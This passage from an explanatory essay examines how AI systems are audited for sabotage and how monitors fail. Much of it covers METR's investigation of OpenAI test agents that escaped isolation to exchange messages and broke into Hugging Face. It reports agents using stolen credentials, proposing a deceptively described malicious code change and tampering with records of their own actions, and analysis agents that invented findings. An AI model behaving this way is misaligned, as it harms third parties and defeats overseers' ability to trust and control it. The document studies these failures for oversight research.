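They measured the result by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the auditor gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen sabotaged project than to a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three sabotaged projects score 90, 70 and 40, and three honest ones score 60, 30 and 20. The sabotaged project scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

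The narrow investigations beat the lone judge by about 0.09 AUROC, or about nine more pairs ranked correctly in every hundred. Yudelson and colleagues say this is within noise, and the work is unfinished. If an auditor with a true AUROC of 0.7 scored nine sabotaged and nine honest projects once each, luck alone would typically move its measured AUROC by about 0.13 in either direction. Comparing two methods on the same projects reduces the noise, but a gain of 0.09 could still disappear in a larger test.

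The result for debate may have been disappointing because the debaters couldn't find the altered part of the project either. They would then be much like the honest debater facing an obfuscated argument. Dividing the search gives each agent a definite question, such as whether the test data also appeared in training.

Other evidence suggests that narrow questions make AI judges stricter. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked models whether a response broke one rule, and then whether it broke any rule in a longer list that included the first. In one case, a chatbot told a user that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule about medical and other regulated advice, but found none when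 it saw OpenAI's full behaviour guidelines, which include that rule.

Almost all the inconsistencies that Liao and colleagues found were of this kind, and they became more common as the list grew. Telling the judge to reason in a structured way did not reliably help, but further training and clearer rules did. A reviewer who asks a model to check for every problem at once should expect it to miss some that it would recognise if asked about each separately. The stricter verdict isn't always the correct one, however.

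Splitting the search among investigators can produce more false alarms. If 50 investigators each raise a false alarm on 2% of honest projects, and their errors are independent, at least one will flag any given honest project 64% of the time. Somebody then has to decide which alarms to believe, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. Narrow checks can also miss a flaw that depends on several parts of a project together. McAleese and colleagues did not test their critic on bugs spread over many lines.

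Any such test must include honest versions. In a trial at Anthropic, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated auditing agent examine five models together. The pair identified all three that had learned to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two benign ones. That is a good result, but the three sabotaging models had not been trained to hide their behaviour, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

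A dispute from November 2026 shows why an audit is hard to interpret without such a comparison. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026), the head of a dating company asked Google's Gemini 4 Neon to check his code for sabotage by Anthropic's models. Neon reported that Claude had removed some of the members' stated preferences and intentionally damaged another feature. Anthropic denies that Claude secretly sabotages code. The dating company's logs may show what Claude changed, but Neon's report is poor evidence of intent because Neon was told whom to suspect. The report is even weaker evidence if nobody has tested how often Neon makes the same accusation about innocent code.

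### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but had found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to examine what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the incident and the methods its investigators used.

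The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, so they could read only a tiny part of this material. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at a cost of about $400,000. These agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable", often managed other agents and produced well over a thousand pages.

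The investigators read selected passages themselves and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They also checked some of the most important facts against evidence that did not depend on the agents' summaries:

| Question | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the transcripts cover most of the agents involved? | Draw 100 messages at random and look for the action that wrote each one | These agents wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages |
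| Did the reconstructed times of actions hold up? | Compare them with 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved | Reasonably accurate |
| Had the analysis missed messages in other parts of the same storage area? | Examine a random sample of the remaining entries with an OpenAI researcher | No sign of intentional communication |

Random sampling makes the first check fairly strong, because a gap in the collection would probably show up among 100 messages. The check doesn't show whether the analysis agents understood the messages they had found. People could in principle estimate that too by checking a random sample of the agents' claims. But METR found that even a short passage was hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context, so each check would take a long time.

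The errors METR did find were serious. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

Errors of judgement were harder to catch. One agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and had given it a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR had a second analysis agent review the same behaviour, it suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found more generally that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

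Asking a second AI agent therefore moved the account further from METR's own reading. The second agent was not told to argue the opposite case, so this was not a failed debate. But it suggests that a reviewer with the same bias as the first can make an error look better supported, as the theory of shared mistakes would predict.

Some of METR's numbers also depend heavily on how the analysis agents interpreted a question. The analysis agents found that at least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. METR reports the lower figure and says it is probably too low.

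The tampering created a further problem, because debate theory assumes that debaters cannot alter the evidence. The agents under investigation had altered a few of the records, making at least 96 transcripts show something other than the command they had run. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to recognise, but its search missed some tampering that METR already knew about, and more sophisticated tampering might leave no trace.

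METR also couldn't rule out deliberate deception by its analysts. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, accounted for about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed no specific lies but were not confident they would have detected one.

These doubts affect some conclusions more than others. The existence of the message board and the number of messages rest on records that people could inspect or count in several ways. METR's account of why the agents joined the attack depends more on which passages the analysis agents selected and how they summarised them. METR published direct quotations from the agents' reasoning that support its account, but readers cannot tell how representative the quotations are.

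METR believes that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but says that a human investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available. The agents' investigation was not compared with another method, and OpenAI's own report drew partly on METR's work, so agreement between the two would not be independent confirmation. The case is good evidence that AI agents can make an otherwise infeasible investigation possible, but it can't show how accurate that investigation was, because METR could list only the errors it found.
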